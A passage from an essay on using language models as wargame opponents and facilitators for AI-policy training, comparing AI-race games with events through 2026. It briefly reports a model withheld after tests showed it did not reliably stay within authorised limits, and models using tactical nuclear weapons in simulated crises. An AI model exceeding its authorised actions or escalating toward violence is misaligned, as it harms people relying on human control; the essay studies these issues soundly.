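Speed is the clearest advantage of using models as players. An exercise about an AI failure that takes a small group 20 minutes or more runs in under a minute on a home computer's graphics card. Hogan and Brennen used this speed to play a crisis between two invented countries 60 times. When both leaders were "doves", told to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in one of 20 games. With one hawk and one dove it broke out in four, and with two hawks in 14. The designers took this as a sign that character affects the outcome, but warned against trusting the raw probabilities. The test is rather easy, because the hawks were told to pursue their goals even if this meant starting a war. The results show that the models follow instructions, which a training game needs, but not that they act like real leaders.

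The CIA has tried Snow Globe with its own staff in mind. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game in April 2025 in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with help from AI assistants. Each player could choose assistants with different temperaments, such as a pacifist, an aggressor or a strategist. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. With six players, an average of exactly 4.25 is only possible if four people answered, so "three-quarters" means three people. They also all agreed that their assistants seemed accurate, but that impression doesn't show that the answers were correct.

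An AI assistant that suggests an overlooked option could help a fellow who is stuck, as players on government teams often are, but it could also do the thinking the fellow came to practise. The CIA's players were generally receptive to their assistants' advice, and only one, who had much more experience writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. A fellowship could have players write down their own plan before consulting the assistant, then record what they changed.

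Model opponents can also teach false lessons about other countries. When Brennan and colleagues tested a small model from 2023, it often drifted towards diplomacy even when its character was supposed to be aggressive. Fellows who played against it might conclude that China always ends up negotiating. More recent models can err in the other direction. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play 21 nuclear crises against one another, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game. No human teams played the same crises, so the study doesn't show how much more warlike the models were than people. But the difference between the older and newer models suggests that a trainee may be learning the habits of one model.

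The best-known direct comparison, the 2024 study *Human vs. Machine* led by Max Lamparth, compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI models in a fictional US–China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' simulated team discussions contained little real disagreement, and giving the simulated players extreme personalities hardly changed what they did. Hogan and Brennen point out that players in that study chose from fixed options, while players in Snow Globe write freely, which might explain why their personalities mattered more in Snow Globe.

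All of those models are now old, and newer ones may argue more convincingly. No published study seems to compare 2026 models with experts in the same crisis. Green's method would be a good test. Researchers could give models the roles in disguised disputes, let them negotiate, and see how often they reach the real outcome. They would need new disputes, ideally ones that ended after the model's training, because Green published his cases online and a model might recognise them.

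Model-run games help trainees mostly by making wargames easier to access. Someone in a town with no AI policy group could play one at any time, then replay it with one decision changed. The free single-player election game mentioned earlier allows this, but its developers question whether one player can experience the unexpected effects that make group exercises powerful, and whether an AI should do the scoring.

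Replacing human players with a model probably loses the most in negotiation. A person can get bored, hold a grudge or notice that you are bluffing. A model can write sentences that suggest all of these, but nobody has shown that practising against it prepares someone to negotiate with people. Green's experiments give a reason for doubt, because thinking about the other side didn't help people predict its decisions, while interacting with people who played that side did. Practising with a model might work as well as practising with a person, or no better than imagining the other side.

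Models may do more harm as facilitators than as opponents, because a beginner playing alone has nobody to dispute the model's rulings. Hogan and Brennen consider a model's tendency to make things up essential, because somebody has to invent what happens next. A sensible compromise might be to have the model draft two or three possible outcomes and a human facilitator pick one and explain why. This would also make rulings less hurried.

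The AI Futures Project's planned online version raises these questions only if models take some of the roles. People who play one another online still do most of the negotiating they would do in person. If models fill empty seats, organisers should at least tell players which ones, so that they know which behaviour to distrust.

### Comparing the games with events

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 43 games ended in July 2024, and enough has happened since to make some rough comparisons with real events, though each comparison depends heavily on what counts as a match.

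No team in those games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. But a leading company in a competitive market has held back a model for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

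This only partly tests the pattern, because teams in the game choose at the very end, when they are about to deploy a system that could determine who controls the future and a rival may deploy one first. A company that shelves one release loses much less by waiting, since it can still sell its existing models and bring out a safer one later. OpenAI also had test results from the model itself, while teams in the game have to decide before the safety roll. People may well find it easier to stop after a failed test than when the odds merely look poor.

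The shelved release counts against a broader claim that some players might take from the game, that AI companies never slow down for safety. A fair test of the narrower claim would require a company that believes it has built something decisive, seriously doubts that it is safe and sees a rival close behind. If such a company waited even once, it would be too strong to say that real companies in that position never do.

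Deals to limit AI were rare in the games, and somebody usually broke them. In the real world, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

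Neither agreement limits how capable either country's AI may become, which is the kind of deal that rarely appeared in the games, so the agreements don't show that the games were too pessimistic. The record so far fits the claim that such deals are rare, but almost anyone would have predicted that without playing. The record doesn't test the claim about cheating, because a promise to talk contains little that a country could secretly break.

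Gruetzemacher and colleagues say theft is common in their games, but they count model weights and algorithmic secrets together, which makes it easier to find real events that match. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and computing systems to benefit China. Employees also steal secrets in the games, but this wasn't a theft of weights. A month later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to train their own models on answers from its model, Claude. This copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, and the games' designers could reasonably count it as theft or not.

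No government or company seems to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading American model. A successful spy would try to keep the theft secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The AI Futures exercise assumes such a theft by April 2027, so nobody can yet check that part of its scenario against real events.

The games can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which of these events one chooses. Facilitators reported that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements with other countries. One could cite Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office as a match, though that order was domestic, or his administration's later agreement to the dialogue with China as a mismatch. China invaded Taiwan in about a third of the more recent games and hasn't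 done so in reality, but a full game covers eight to twelve years, so it is too early to count that as an error.

A fairer comparison would start with a list of the patterns and a rule for scoring each one, both written before anyone looks at the news. It would also need forecasts from people who hadn't played, as in Green's experiments, because nearly everyone already expects some outcomes, such as more cyberattacks. Before their next cohort plays, organisers could ask fellows and a few outside experts whether, for example, the United States and China will agree to inspect each other's data centres by the end of 2027. They could then run several separate games and record whether the two countries do so by that date in each one. In 2028 they could check whether the games were more accurate than the forecasts.
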